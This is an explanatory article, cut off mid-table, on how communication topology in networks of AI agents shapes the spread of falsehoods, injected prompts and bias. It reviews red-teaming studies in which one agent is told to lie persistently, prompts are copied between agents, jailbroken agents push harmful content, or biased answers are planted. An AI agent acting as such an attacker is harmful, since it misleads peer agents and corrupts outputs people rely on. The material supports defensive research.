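# How communication topology shapes the spread of malicious information in networks of AI agents

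## What is a communication topology, and what does it mean for information to spread?

An AI agent is a language model that receives messages, keeps some record of what has happened, and then sends messages or acts. Developers often run several agents together so that the agents can divide a task or check each other's answers. The communication topology of such a group is the graph of which agents can send messages to which others. It matters for safety because the links that carry useful corrections also carry errors, and an attacker who controls one agent can use those links to reach the rest.

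In a small experiment in *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked six agents, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each of 153 statements was true or false. Each agent first answered alone and gave a reason. On each later turn, it read the answers and reasons of the agents linked to it and answered again. Five of the agents were honest. The sixth, the attacker, was instructed to give the wrong answer, invent a reason for it and keep arguing with anyone who disagreed. The honest agents started at about 94% correct, and by the tenth turn they had fallen to between 67% and 84%, depending on the shape of the network. The networks differed only in their links, and therefore in the attacker's position, while the model, the statements and the attacker's instructions stayed the same.

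### Links, distances and five small networks

In graph theory terms, each agent is a node, and a directed link runs from a sender to a receiver. Two agents that can write to each other are joined by two directed links, which most drawings show as a single line. An agent's degree is the number of links it has; when links are one-way, incoming and outgoing links must be counted separately. The distance between two agents, or shortest path length, is the smallest number of links a message must cross to get from one to the other.

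An adjacency matrix records the same information as a drawing of the network in a square table, with one row and one column per agent. Each entry is 1 where a link exists and 0 elsewhere. For six agents in a line with two-way links, the second row is 1 0 1 0 0 0, because agent 2 exchanges messages only with agents 1 and 3. Papers differ on which direction an entry represents. Yu and colleagues use a 1 in row *i* and column *j* to mean that *i* sends to *j*, while *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses it to mean that *j* sends to *i*. The difference matters only when some links are one-way, because a reader who mixes up the conventions will then mistake the agents that spread a claim for the agents that receive it.

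Experiments often use five shapes. A chain is a line of agents, and a ring is a chain whose ends are linked. A star has one central agent linked to all the others, which have no links among themselves. A wheel is a star whose outer agents also form a ring. In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other. The numbers below are for networks of six agents with two-way links.

| Network | Links | Degree of each agent | Average distance | Spectral radius |
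|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 at the ends, 2 elsewhere | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Star | 5 | 5 at the centre, 1 elsewhere | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| Wheel | 10 | 5 at the centre, 3 elsewhere | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The average distance is calculated over all fifteen pairs of agents. In the star, five pairs include the centre and are one link apart, while the other ten are two links apart, so the average is 25/15, or about 1.67. The chain has the same number of links as the star, but its agents are considerably further apart on average. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to how quickly information can spread.

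A topology's name can also be misleading. The network that Yu and colleagues call a star is a wheel by the definitions above. They report its efficiency (the average of 1/distance over all pairs of agents) as 0.833, which is the value for a six-agent wheel. A six-agent star would have 0.667.

### Spectral radius and eigenvector centrality

The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, and counting copies of a message helps show what it means. Suppose the centre of the six-agent star holds one copy of a false claim, and in each round every copy is replaced by one new copy at each neighbour. After one round there are five copies, one at each outer agent. The outer agents can write only to the centre, so after two rounds all five copies are there. After three rounds there are 25. The total grows fivefold every two rounds, or by an average factor of √5 ≈ 2.24 per round,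 which is the star's spectral radius.

In the ring, every copy makes two, so the factor is 2. In the complete graph, it is 5. The chain's factor is slightly lower than the ring's because a copy at either end can go to only one neighbor. For a two-way chain of *n* agents, the factor is exactly 2cos(π/(*n*+1)), or about 1.80 for six agents. *Bipartition of graphs based on the normalized cut and spectral methods* (2012) gives this formula and the corresponding eigenvectors.

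The differences in spectral radius between shapes widen as networks grow. At a hundred agents, the ring still has a spectral radius of 2, the chain is just below 2, and the complete graph is at 99. The star is at almost 10, with only 99 links. Its growth comes entirely from its hub, an agent with far more links than most others in its network, because the other agents still have one link each.

Eigenvector centrality gives each agent a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so an agent ranks highly when its neighbours do. In the star, if each outer agent scores 1 and the centre scores *c*, the centre's neighbours total 5 and an outer agent's only neighbour scores *c*. Each total must equal the agent's own score times a common factor, so 5 = factor × *c* and *c* = factor × 1. The factor and *c* are therefore both √5, which means the centre scores about 2.24 times as high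 as an outer agent. The common factor is again the spectral radius. In the wheel, the centre scores only 1.45 times as high, since the outer agents now add to one another's scores. In the ring and the complete graph, all agents score the same. In the chain, the two middle agents score about 2.25 times as high as the two at the ends, even though no agent has more than two links.

These figures all assume two-way links, but many agent systems pass work in only one direction. *Illusion* (2026), a paper on hiding a system's topology from attackers who read its messages, models such systems as directed acyclic graphs, in which no route leads back to its starting point. The spectral radius of such a graph is zero, because every copy in the count above eventually reaches an agent with no outgoing links. This does not make the system safe, because a false claim at the head of a one-way chain can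 still reach every agent after it, even though it cannot circulate. For one-way systems, it is probably more useful to ask which agents are downstream of the compromised one and how far away they are.

### What travels along the links

Some malicious content works by getting an agent to obey it, without having to convince the agent that anything is true. An injected prompt is an instruction planted in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that the agent then follows or forwards. By 2024 it was clear that such content could pass from agent to agent. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), cites *Prompt Infection*, in which a compromised agent copied a malicious prompt to others, and *Agent Smith*, in which a doctored image played the same role.

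Misinformation is a false claim that agents may come to believe and repeat. Researchers cannot observe an agent's beliefs directly, so they count it as believing a claim if its messages give the claim as its own answer or build on it. An agent that weighs a claim against the information it already has can also reject it and tell its neighbours why. The links between agents can then carry corrections as well as the false claim, which does not normally happen with an instruction that agents simply carry out.

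A committed agent always promotes one position and never changes it. The position need not be false. It might be one of two equally good names for the same object, where no evidence could settle the choice and the outcome depends on how many agents push each way. The liar in the six-agent experiment was not quite a committed agent, since under pressure from its honest neighbours its own answers drifted up to about 50% correct. An attacker that its neighbours can persuade is presumably less dangerous than one they can't, so results for one kind need checking before they are applied to the other.

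### From copies to epidemics

The copy count is flawed because it lets copies multiply forever. Infection models add recovery. The two most important are the SIS and SIR models, which *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) reviews at length. In both, an infected node infects each susceptible neighbour at some rate β and recovers at some rate μ. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a recovered node can catch the infection again, so the infection may persist in a large network. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), recovery is permanent and every outbreak eventually ends.

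The reproduction number is the average number of new infections that one infected node causes when almost all the others are clean. If every node has *k* neighbours, it is roughly *k*β/μ. An infection can spread widely if this number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. The epidemic threshold is the value of β/μ above which an infection can spread widely. When nodes differ in degree, the spectral radius replaces *k*, so the threshold is approximately one divided by the spectral radius. For the six-agent networks, that gives 0.50 for the ring, 0.45 for the star and 0.20 for the complete graph. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extended the result to a wide family of infection models on two-way networks, and found that the shape of the network affects the threshold only through the spectral radius.

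One divided by the spectral radius only approximates the threshold. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) points out that this value is a lower bound on the true threshold, and equals it only in simplified versions of the models. An infection below that value dies out, but one slightly above it may die out too. With only six nodes there is no sharp boundary, because chance will eventually end any outbreak.

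Niu and colleagues apply the ideas of infection and recovery fairly literally to language models. An agent is susceptible while the claim is absent from the text it is working with. It becomes exposed when the claim arrives, and infectious once it asserts the claim or passes it on as true. It counts as corrected when it explicitly rejects the claim and still has the correcting evidence available. If that evidence later drops out of its working text, the agent becomes susceptible again, so the model falls somewhere between SIS and SIR.

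In the simplest case of their model, all agents are equally susceptible and every link carries the same exposure. The reproduction number is then the product of the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim, the amount of exposure per link, and the spectral radius. They then ran six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 and planted a false claim at one of them. One exposure in three led to adoption, and an infectious agent wrote once along each of its links. The formula therefore predicts 0.67 immediate converts on a ring and 1.67 on a complete graph, matching the observed averages.

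Although the reproduction number was 1.67, the false report's spread did not grow out of control. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and only two of the six had a source weak enough for the report to override. On the complete graph, the report reached every agent that could be persuaded in one step, so it could spread no further. A reproduction number describes the start of an outbreak, which may be most of the outbreak in a group this small.

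### Three ways to measure the damage

Researchers can measure spread by how many agents end up adopting the malicious content, how quickly they adopt it, or whether the system's final output changes. A network that is more resistant than another by one of these measures may be less resistant by a different one.

The grok-4.3 experiment shows that a claim can spread equally far in two networks but at different speeds. In its third network, each agent had four neighbours. In the runs that the experimenters followed to the end, the claim converted an average of one third of the other agents, the same share as on the complete graph, but it sometimes took an extra step. That delay might matter to a defender whose monitor is slow to react, but the final count doesn't show it.

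The gap between the agents' decisions and the group's output can be larger. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They replaced some responses with biased ones and compared each run with an unaltered one. In one network, which they call a mesh, each agent hears from three of the other four (other authors use the word for other networks of peers without a central agent). When they replaced four of the five responses in the second of three rounds, the agents' later decisions changed in 10% of cases with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but the group's majority vote changed in only 5%.

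Yu and colleagues, by contrast, did not have the agents vote. Their 67% and 84% are the honest agents' average accuracies, and a vote among the same agents could have been more or less accurate. It would have kept many errors out of the final answer if different agents erred on different statements, but none if all the agents erred on the same ones.

### Why the graph is only part of the system

Chataigner and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a graph, a schedule that sets which agents respond in each round, and a rule that produces the final answer. Two systems with the same graph can have different schedules and answer rules.

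Their star shows how much the order of answering can matter. The centre answers first, the outer four agents answer after reading it, and the centre then reads their replies and decides. A false answer at the centre therefore reaches every outer agent before that agent has formed its own view. With the same links, the outer agents could instead answer first, and each would then have an independent judgement on record when the centre's message arrived. Some evidence suggests that a prior answer helps. On the complete graph, Chataigner and colleagues replaced agents' responses either in the opening round, before any agent had answered, or one round later. With Qwen3-8B, the agents whose responses were replaced were less likely to change their next decision when the replacement came later. The researchers suggest that the honest answer in an agent's history weakens the influence of the planted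 one, which seems plausible, although they did not test this separately.

The rule for choosing the final answer can matter just as much. If two of five agents on a complete graph have adopted a false claim, a majority vote still returns the truth, but a single designated agent returns the false claim if it is one of the two. Chataigner and colleagues used a vote for their complete graph and mesh but a designated agent for their chain, ring and star, so their comparisons between those groups mix the effect of the links with the effect of the rule.

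Shared memory can make the drawn graph misleading. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in multi-agent systems, lists a shared message pool as one of four typical communication structures, alongside layered, centralised and decentralised ones. Although a pool looks like a star when drawn, with a message store at its centre, it works much like a complete graph, because the store doesn't filter what agents write and every claim is immediately available to all of them. Adding a shared notebook to a chain of agents has a similar effect. Stored text also lasts, and Xu and colleagues report that malicious effects persist for a long time once an attack has reached agents' memory. In the infection models, this kind of memory lowers the recovery rate, which raises the reproduction number even if the links don't change.

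## Which small networks best resist one agent that spreads falsehoods?

Experiments comparing small networks give conflicting results about which is safest. In the six-agent experiment by Yu and colleagues, the chain resisted a persistent liar best. When Chataigner and colleagues planted a single biased answer in groups of five, decisions changed most in the chain and the ring. In a third study, one-way lines of agents coped worst with a faulty member and hierarchies coped best. The complete graph did reasonably well in the first two experiments. Most of the conflict seems to come from differences in where the falsehood entered, how long it lasted and whether agents had already formed a view when it reached them.

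### A persistent liar among six agents

Yu and colleagues tested the agents on the 153 factual statements, 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions and 113 school mathematics problems. Besides the chain, ring, complete graph and wheel (which they call a star), they used a small tree with one agent at the root, two on the second level and three on the third. The version published in July 2025 gives the same accuracy figures as the 2024 preprint.

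The table gives the honest agents' average accuracy at the tenth turn, in percent. Brackets show the percentage points lost relative to a run in which all six agents were honest.

| Network | Links | Facts | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 84.2 (−9.5) | 65.4 (−0.4) | 83.7 (−3.9) |
| Complete graph | 15 | 80.4 (−13.1) | 58.3 (−5.5) | 85.8 (−3.5) |
| Ring | 6 | 78.2 (−13.7) | 61.4 (−2.9) | 83.9 (−4.9) |
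| Tree | 5 | 75.0 (−17.6) | 57.5 (−5.4) | 83.0 (−4.6) |
| Wheel | 10 | 66.8 (−26.1) | 53.5 (−13.1) | 84.8 (−4.6) |

The chain ranks first and the wheel last on both facts and commonsense. On mathematics, the complete graph ranks first and the tree last, but less than three points separate them. Yu and colleagues averaged three runs and report variances of around 0.001, which would make each average uncertain by roughly two points. The mathematics ranking and the gap between the ring and the complete graph on facts could therefore easily be due to chance.

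The mathematics ranking also depends on when the experiment stopped. Accuracy on the complete graph rose from 87.1% to 89.6% over the first three turns, as honest agents corrected one another, and then declined. It was still falling by about one percentage point per turn at the end, while accuracy on the chain had almost levelled off.

One recorded exchange suggests why facts were easier to attack than sums. The agents were judging the statement that, by the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed. Two attackers on a complete graph called it misleading because it leaves out that energy changes form. By the fourth turn, an honest agent had agreed to mark it false. The agent still had the physics right, but it had accepted a stricter standard for calling a sentence true. A sum probably leaves less room for this kind of argument because every agent can redo it.

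The choice of model mattered more than the choice of network. With Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, final accuracy on facts was 29% on the chain, 20% on the tree, 19% on the complete graph, 15% on the ring and 9% on the wheel. Guessing would score 50%, so most of the honest agents had adopted the attacker's answers. The chain mainly delayed this, with accuracy falling below 50% at the sixth turn, compared with the third on the wheel. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the losses may differ in size for current systems.

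### The number of links and the attacker's position

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. But their five networks differ in both the number of links and the attacker's position. The attacker was always the first agent, which put it at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the wheel. The paper's table of attacker positions and its centrality figures confirm these placements.

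Those figures give the attacker an eigenvector centrality of 0.232 in the chain, 0.408 in the ring and the complete graph, 0.512 in the tree and 0.544 in the wheel. The scores are scaled so that their squares add up to one within each network. A direct calculation gives the same values. An agent at the end of a six-agent chain scores 0.232, while one in the middle would score 0.521. The hub of a six-agent wheel scores 0.544, and the hub of a pure star would score 0.707.

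Sorting the networks by the attacker's centrality gives the same order as the results on facts. The chain comes first, then the ring and the complete graph, then the tree, and finally the wheel. The commonsense results also fit this order. Only 2 of the 120 possible rankings of five networks would fit, so a match on any one dataset is unlikely to be a coincidence, although five networks is a very small sample.

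Two pairs of networks help separate the effect of the attacker's position from the effect of density. The chain and the tree both have five links, but the attacker is much more central in the tree, where accuracy on facts fell 17.6 points, compared with 9.5 in the chain. The attacker is equally central in the ring and the complete graph, which have 6 and 15 links, and accuracy fell 13.7 and 13.1 points respectively. The complete graph's spectral radius is two and a half times the ring's, so a simple infection model with the same infection rate for both would predict much faster spread in the complete graph. Across all five networks, the number of links has almost no relation to final accuracy on facts (a rank correlation of −0.1).

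Yu and colleagues measured the relation between attacker centrality and accuracy with Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They found −0.90 on facts, −0.90 on commonsense and +0.10 on mathematics. One should expect strong negative values if central attackers do more damage, but Yu and colleagues concluded from these results that standard graph measures predict safety poorly.

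They preferred their own measure, the share of shortest paths that start at the attacker or run through it. They report its correlation with accuracy on facts as +0.70, but the values they list give −0.70. They seem to have reversed the sign, which is reasonable for a measure of vulnerability, without doing the same for centrality. If centrality's sign were reversed too, its correlation would average 0.57 over the three datasets, compared with the 0.37 they report for their own measure.

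This makes position a good candidate explanation, but their one direct test of it gives little support. On the commonsense questions, Yu and colleagues moved the attacker and ran the experiment again:

| Network | Original position | Accuracy | New position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | End | 65.4 | Second agent | 67.5 |
| Tree | Root | 57.5 | Root's left child | 58.0 |
| Wheel | Hub | 53.5 | Outer agent | 55.5 |

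Moving the attacker off the wheel's hub raised accuracy by only two points, and the wheel still did worse than the other four networks. In the chain, a more central attacker did slightly less damage. These differences are small compared with the noise, since accuracy in the chain with the relocated attacker jumped by five points between two consecutive turns. Even so, the attacker's centrality can't fully explain the differences between networks on commonsense questions. Nobody moved the attacker in the tests on factual statements, where the networks differed most and the results would have been more informative.

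The mix of messages that each honest agent reads may also matter. The attacker reaches everyone directly in both the wheel and the complete graph, but an outer agent in the wheel hears only two other honest agents, compared with four in the complete graph. That could explain why the wheel did worse than the complete graph despite having fewer links.

The argument against dense networks is stronger with two attackers. On facts, the complete graph then fell to 58.5%, barely above the wheel's 57.0%, while the ring kept 71.7% and the chain 81.4%. Adding the second attacker lowered the complete graph's result by another 22 points and the chain's by only 3. The attackers' positions probably matter here too. In the paper's examples with two attackers, they are the first two agents, so on a chain only one honest agent would be in direct contact with either of them, while on the complete graph every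 honest agent is in direct contact with both.

The paper's other main claim, that larger systems are more vulnerable, doesn't fit its own results very well. As honest agents were added against a single attacker, the tree's accuracy rose to 83.9%, then fell to 82.6%, still above its original level. The wheel's accuracy rose from 66.8% with five honest agents to 74.9% with seven, then fell to 71.1% with nine.

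### Bias and harmful content

The same networks resisted stereotypes almost completely. Yu and colleagues told the attacker to defend claims such as that all men are terrible communicators. With GPT-4o-mini, the honest agents were at least 99.8% correct at the tenth turn in every network. They also influenced the attacker, whose accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% on the complete graph but never passed 10.9% in the tree. An attacker that hears from more honest agents seems more likely to concede.

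Harmful instructions did not spread either in a test that placed one ordinary agent on a complete graph with five attackers, which were GPT-3.5-Turbo agents with prompts that broke their safety training. An automatic moderation tool gave the attackers' messages an average toxicity score of 0.920 and the ordinary agent's messages 0.097. The test was severe, but it covered only one network, so it can't show how networks compare.

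Yu and colleagues attribute both results to safety training, which teaches a model to recognise crude prejudice and dangerous requests but not plausible false facts. Not every model resists bias, though. With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, accuracy on the stereotype questions fell from about 96% to between 69% and 73% on the chain, the tree and the complete graph. The three results were close, so the network's shape made little difference for that model.

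### A single planted answer among five agents

Chataigner and colleagues controlled the false message more tightly by replacing an agent's response with a fixed text, rather than instructing the agent to lie. The agent answered normally afterward. Their agents used records of real people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would return to hospital within 30 days. The planted answer was always yes for men and no for women, with a blunt stereotype as the reason.

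The experiments used 1,000 records per task and five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, also ran in a mode that reasons at length before answering. The main measure is the share of decisions that differed from those in an unaltered run with the same random seed, whether or not the change was an error.

The pattern was nearly the reverse of the six-agent result. Planting one, two or three answers had little effect on the complete graph and the mesh, but a single planted answer changed many decisions in the chain and the ring. The table gives figures for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the three tasks.

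| Network | Answers replaced | Whose later decisions | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | Four of five, opening round | All agents | 12% |
| Star | Centre | Outer agents | 27% |
| Star | Centre | Centre's own final answer | 22% |
| Star | One to three outer agents | Centre | Almost none |
| Star | All four outer agents | Centre | About 13% |
| Chain | First agent | Second agent | About 25% |
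| Chain | Second agent | Third agent | 32% |
| Ring | Fourth agent | First agent's final answer | 28% |
| Ring | Fifth agent | First agent's final answer | About 14% |

The star results show the effect of position most clearly, because the links and the number of agents stay fixed. One false answer at the centre did more damage than four at the edge. The outer agents have no earlier answer to compare with the centre's. The centre can compare four replies and also has its own first answer in its history. For both Qwen3.5 models, and for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, however, changes at the centre increased with each outer agent replaced.

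In the chain, a planted answer generally did more damage when it entered later. For Gemma-4-26B, replacing the first agent's answer changed an average of 17% of decisions, while replacing the fourth agent's changed 30%. A falsehood that enters later passes through fewer agents that can reconsider it before the final decision.

The ring is a chain with one more step, in which the first agent hears from the fifth and revises its original answer. That step helped, since the first agent's final answer in the ring changed less often than the last agent's answer in the chain, wherever the planted answer entered.

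A planted answer from the ring's fifth agent did half as much damage as one from the fourth, even though the fifth speaks directly to the first agent, which makes the final decision. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent can recognise a crude stereotype when it arrives word for word, but not after another agent has rephrased it. The individual cases they read give this some support. After exposure to the bias, agents often dismissed a woman's education or capital gains as insufficient evidence of a high income, although they had accepted the same evidence before. Some explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender and still changed their answer. An agent further along would see only what looked like a reasonable argument about evidence.

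The effect varied widely between tasks. For Qwen3-8B in the chain, the share of changed decisions reached 44% on hospital readmission and 41% on reoffending, but only 15% on income.

### Four ways a model can respond

A changed decision does not always mean that an agent has adopted the planted answer. Chataigner and colleagues therefore also measured direction, by subtracting the share of decisions that moved away from the planted answer from the share that moved towards it. If 15% move towards it and 5% move away, 20% have changed and the net adoption is 10%. The two measures together give four kinds of response:

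- **Insensitive:** few decisions change. Gemma-4-26B behaved this way on the complete graph and the mesh.
- **Sensitive but undirected:** many decisions change, with no consistent direction. Gemma-4-12B did this in the chain and the ring.
- **Bias-adopting:** many decisions change and most move towards the planted answer. Qwen3-8B was the clear case.
- **Bias-counteracting:** many decisions change and most move away from it, as with Gemma-4-26B in the chain and the ring.

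Gemma-4-26B appears twice, so the response depends on both the model and the network. It also complicates the case against chains, because its decisions changed often in the chain even though the bias itself was not spreading.

A control experiment supports the distinction. When the researchers planted random answers with reasons unrelated to gender, Qwen3-8B changed at least as many decisions in many settings, but with almost no net movement towards the stereotype. Any unexpected message could change the model's decisions, but the message's content determined the direction of the change.

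The same distinction explains why a fairness audit can miss the damage. One common measure compares how often the system correctly answers yes for men and for women. With Qwen3-8B, the gap grew by as much as 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the ring (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with at most 0.25 on the complete graph. With Gemma-4-12B in the chain, planting an answer at the fourth agent changed up to 20% of final decisions, but the gap barely moved because the changes largely cancelled out.

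Some decisions also change without any interference, because the models' output is partly random. For Qwen3.5-9B, two unaltered runs disagreed on 16% to 39% of decisions, depending on the task and the network. Its apparent sensitivity to interference was mostly this random variation. The Gemma models and Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning had almost none, so their results are the most reliable.

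### Faulty members of working teams

In both of these experiments, all the agents had the same job. In many practical systems, agents have different roles, and one agent's mistake becomes another's input. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six existing systems of this kind on writing code, solving mathematics problems, translating and judging texts. They grouped the systems into three structures. Linear teams pass work one way, flat teams talk back and forth, and hierarchical teams combine discussion with one-way reporting.

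The researchers made one agent faulty at a time. They either rewrote its role description so that it would introduce subtle errors, or left the description unchanged and inserted errors into its messages, by default into a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message. Performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear ones, averaged over both methods and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

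The roles of the faulty agents explain much of this ranking. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code and a tester produced the final output, so the team had only the faulty version of the program. In one of the two hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, and a judge that was never faulty heard both. Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same question. This is good evidence that an honest judge helps when it has alternatives to compare, but it doesn't show what happens when the judge is faulty.

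In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues found that corrupting an agent that hands out work did more damage than corrupting one that carries it out. Camel, a two-agent system, scored 25.3 on coding tasks with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT, a linear team modelled on a software company, scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder.

The 5.5-point average also includes cases where injected errors helped. With GPT-3.5, they improved the debate system's text judgements by up to 12.1%. Huang and colleagues think that an obvious error can prompt other agents to recheck the work and fix older mistakes too, or can break a deadlock in a debate. A careful attacker would avoid obvious errors, so these gains probably make hierarchies look safer than they are.

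A linear structure doesn't have to be fragile either. In Self-collaboration, a linear team of three agents, the coding score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 when the coder's role description was corrupted. Telling the agents that they could challenge one another's work raised the score to 70.7. Adding an agent that inspected and corrected messages raised it to 74.4 instead, and using both remedies raised it to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. The first remedy required no new agent, and it improved the score by more than the average gap between a linear team and a hierarchical one.

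*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found almost the opposite ranking when it compared flat, sequential and hierarchical teams under five kinds of message fault. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, while sequential teams completed 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%. The flat team had a second, direct route by which evidence could reach the agents that needed it. The other two had only one route, so a fault there lost the evidence. The hierarchy that did well in Huang and colleagues' study had two debaters feeding a judge. The hierarchy in this study evidently had nothing comparable, so we can't infer much about a team's safety from its being hierarchical unless we know how many independent routes lead to the agent that decides.

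The second route in flat teams prevented many failures but hardly any silent ones, which are the kind an attacker would presumably aim for. Among runs for which the researchers could determine whether a failure had been silent, flat teams failed 32.1% of the time and sequential teams 94.6%. Silent failures made up 51.6% of the flat teams' failures and 18.6% of the sequential teams', so about 17% of these flat runs and nearly 18% of the sequential runs failed silently.

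### Why the rankings conflict

The three studies that introduced false or faulty content differ in almost every respect other than the names of their networks.

| | Yu and colleagues | Chataigner and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it entered | Chain's end, tree's root, wheel's hub | Each position before the final decision | Usually the agent doing the main work |
| How long it lasted | Ten turns | One response | The whole task |
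| Agents' own first answers | Yes, in every network | All agents only on the complete graph and mesh | Depends on the role |
| What counted | Average accuracy of honest agents | Changed decisions | Quality of the team's output |
| Most resistant | Chain | Complete graph and mesh | Hierarchical |
| Least resistant | Wheel | Chain and ring | Linear |

The most important difference between the experiments is that they use "chain" for two different structures. In the six-agent experiment, the chain's links run both ways and every agent answers every turn. An agent in the middle starts with its own answer and hears from a neighbour on each side. An attacker at one end speaks directly to only one agent, whose other neighbour is honest. In the five-agent experiment, the chain is a pipeline. Each agent speaks once, has no earlier answer and sees only the previous agent's response, so if that response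 is false, the agent hears nothing else from its peers. Huang's linear teams are also pipelines, and their later agents often lack the means to reconstruct the correct work. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that the two-way chain ranked first and the one-way lines ranked last.

A longer attack, by contrast, mostly hurts dense networks. In the five-agent complete graph, an agent whose answer had been replaced answered honestly again in the next round, and its neighbours could help correct it. When an answer was planted in the opening round, the disturbance was smaller in the last round than in the one before. A persistent attacker allows no such recovery. In the six-agent experiment, scores on facts fell by 2 points in the chain, 4 in the complete graph and 6 in the wheel after the first exchange of messages. By the tenth turn, the losses had grown to 9, 14 and 28 points. An experiment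 that stopped after one exchange would have found only small differences between the networks.

The final decision rule also contributes, since agents voted only in the complete graph and the mesh in the five-agent experiment. If five agents are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, a single designated agent gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, but a majority vote does so only about 6% of the time. Agents that read one another's messages do not err independently, so the real benefit is smaller. In the mesh with four planted answers, voting halved the share of changed decisions.

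The vote cannot explain the whole difference, because the chain also did worse when the researchers counted individual agents' decisions before any vote. A fairer comparison would give every network the same decision rule, let all agents answer before they exchange messages, and test the same persistent attacker in every position, but none of these studies did all three.

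## Do more links spread errors or correct them?

More links both spread errors and correct them. Each extra neighbour can pass an agent a false claim, but can also tell it that the claim is false. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on whether the agents make different mistakes, and on whether an agent's influence over each neighbour weakens as it gains neighbours. If the agents make the same mistakes and every message reaches every neighbour at full strength, extra links spread many errors and correct few.

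A single message can spread an error or correct one. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's answers with and without a given message from another agent. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 5.7% of messages corrected a wrong answer and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one. With Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size, the messages lowered accuracy on average, so whether a link helps or harms can depend on the model.

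### Removing links one at a time

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the spread of errors and the spread of corrections separately. They had groups of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, they made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the group's answer became wrong. For 500 questions that the group had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer and checked whether the group corrected its answer. They repeated both tests on networks with one-way links, ranging from a chain to a complete graph.

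Both the planted error and the planted correct answer had more effect in the complete graph than in the chain. The error's effect was up to 19% lower in the chain, and the correct answer's effect was 10.5% higher in the complete graph. The real gaps were probably larger, because the score divides each agent's effect by the square root of its degree, which lowers the figures for dense networks. The groups were most accurate at moderate density.

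The evidence that an intermediate density works best is fairly thin, though. In a second comparison, using GPT-4o and six benchmarks, random graphs averaged 85.3% accuracy, chains 84.5% and complete graphs 82.2%. Random graphs beat chains by less than a percentage point on average, and did worse than chains on one of the school mathematics sets. These results are stronger evidence against complete graphs than against chains.

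An attack test in the same paper also casts doubt on the idea that sparse networks are safer. When Shen and colleagues put an adversarial prompt into one agent, simple networks such as the chain and the tree lost up to 11.8% of their performance. Chataigner and colleagues likewise found one-way chains fragile. An attack on such a chain may do a lot of damage even if the average error does not travel far.

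### How many links are enough, and how many are too many?

Niu and colleagues ask whether a network can have enough links to correct honest mistakes but few enough to stop a false claim from multiplying. To answer this, they calculate spread and accuracy separately.

In the spread calculation, a susceptible or exposed agent can become corrected without repeating the claim, either by checking the facts beforehand or by rejecting the claim when it arrives. Susceptibility is the share of agents that don't already hold a correction, multiplied by the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. If half the agents already hold a correction and two thirds of exposed agents adopt the claim, susceptibility is one third.

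Exposure per link is the total exposure that an infectious agent sends across one link before it stops asserting the claim, so faster correction lowers it. Earlier checking lowers susceptibility. The reproduction number is again susceptibility × exposure per link × spectral radius. If every agent has the same number of links, the spectral radius equals that number, so doubling everyone's links doubles the reproduction number.

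In the accuracy calculation, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and one from each neighbour, breaking ties at random. Every answer is correct with the same probability, independently of the others. Suppose there are 32 agents, each 65% accurate alone, and the target accuracy is 90%. The table gives the accuracy of the vote at several degrees.

| Links per agent | Answers in the vote | Accuracy |
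|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 76.5% |
| 14 | 15 | 88.7% |
| 16 | 17 | 90.1% |
| 31 | 32 | 95.8% |

Each agent therefore needs at least 16 links. A fifteenth link would not improve accuracy, because an even number of voters is exactly as accurate as one voter fewer. Returns also shrink quickly, from nearly seven percentage points for the first two links to only 1.4 for going from 14 to 16.

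Niu and colleagues then set the exposure per link at 0.12 and check which networks meet both requirements. When every agent has *k* links, the reproduction number stays below 1 only if *k* is less than 1/(susceptibility × 0.12).

| Susceptibility | Degree must stay below | Degrees that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
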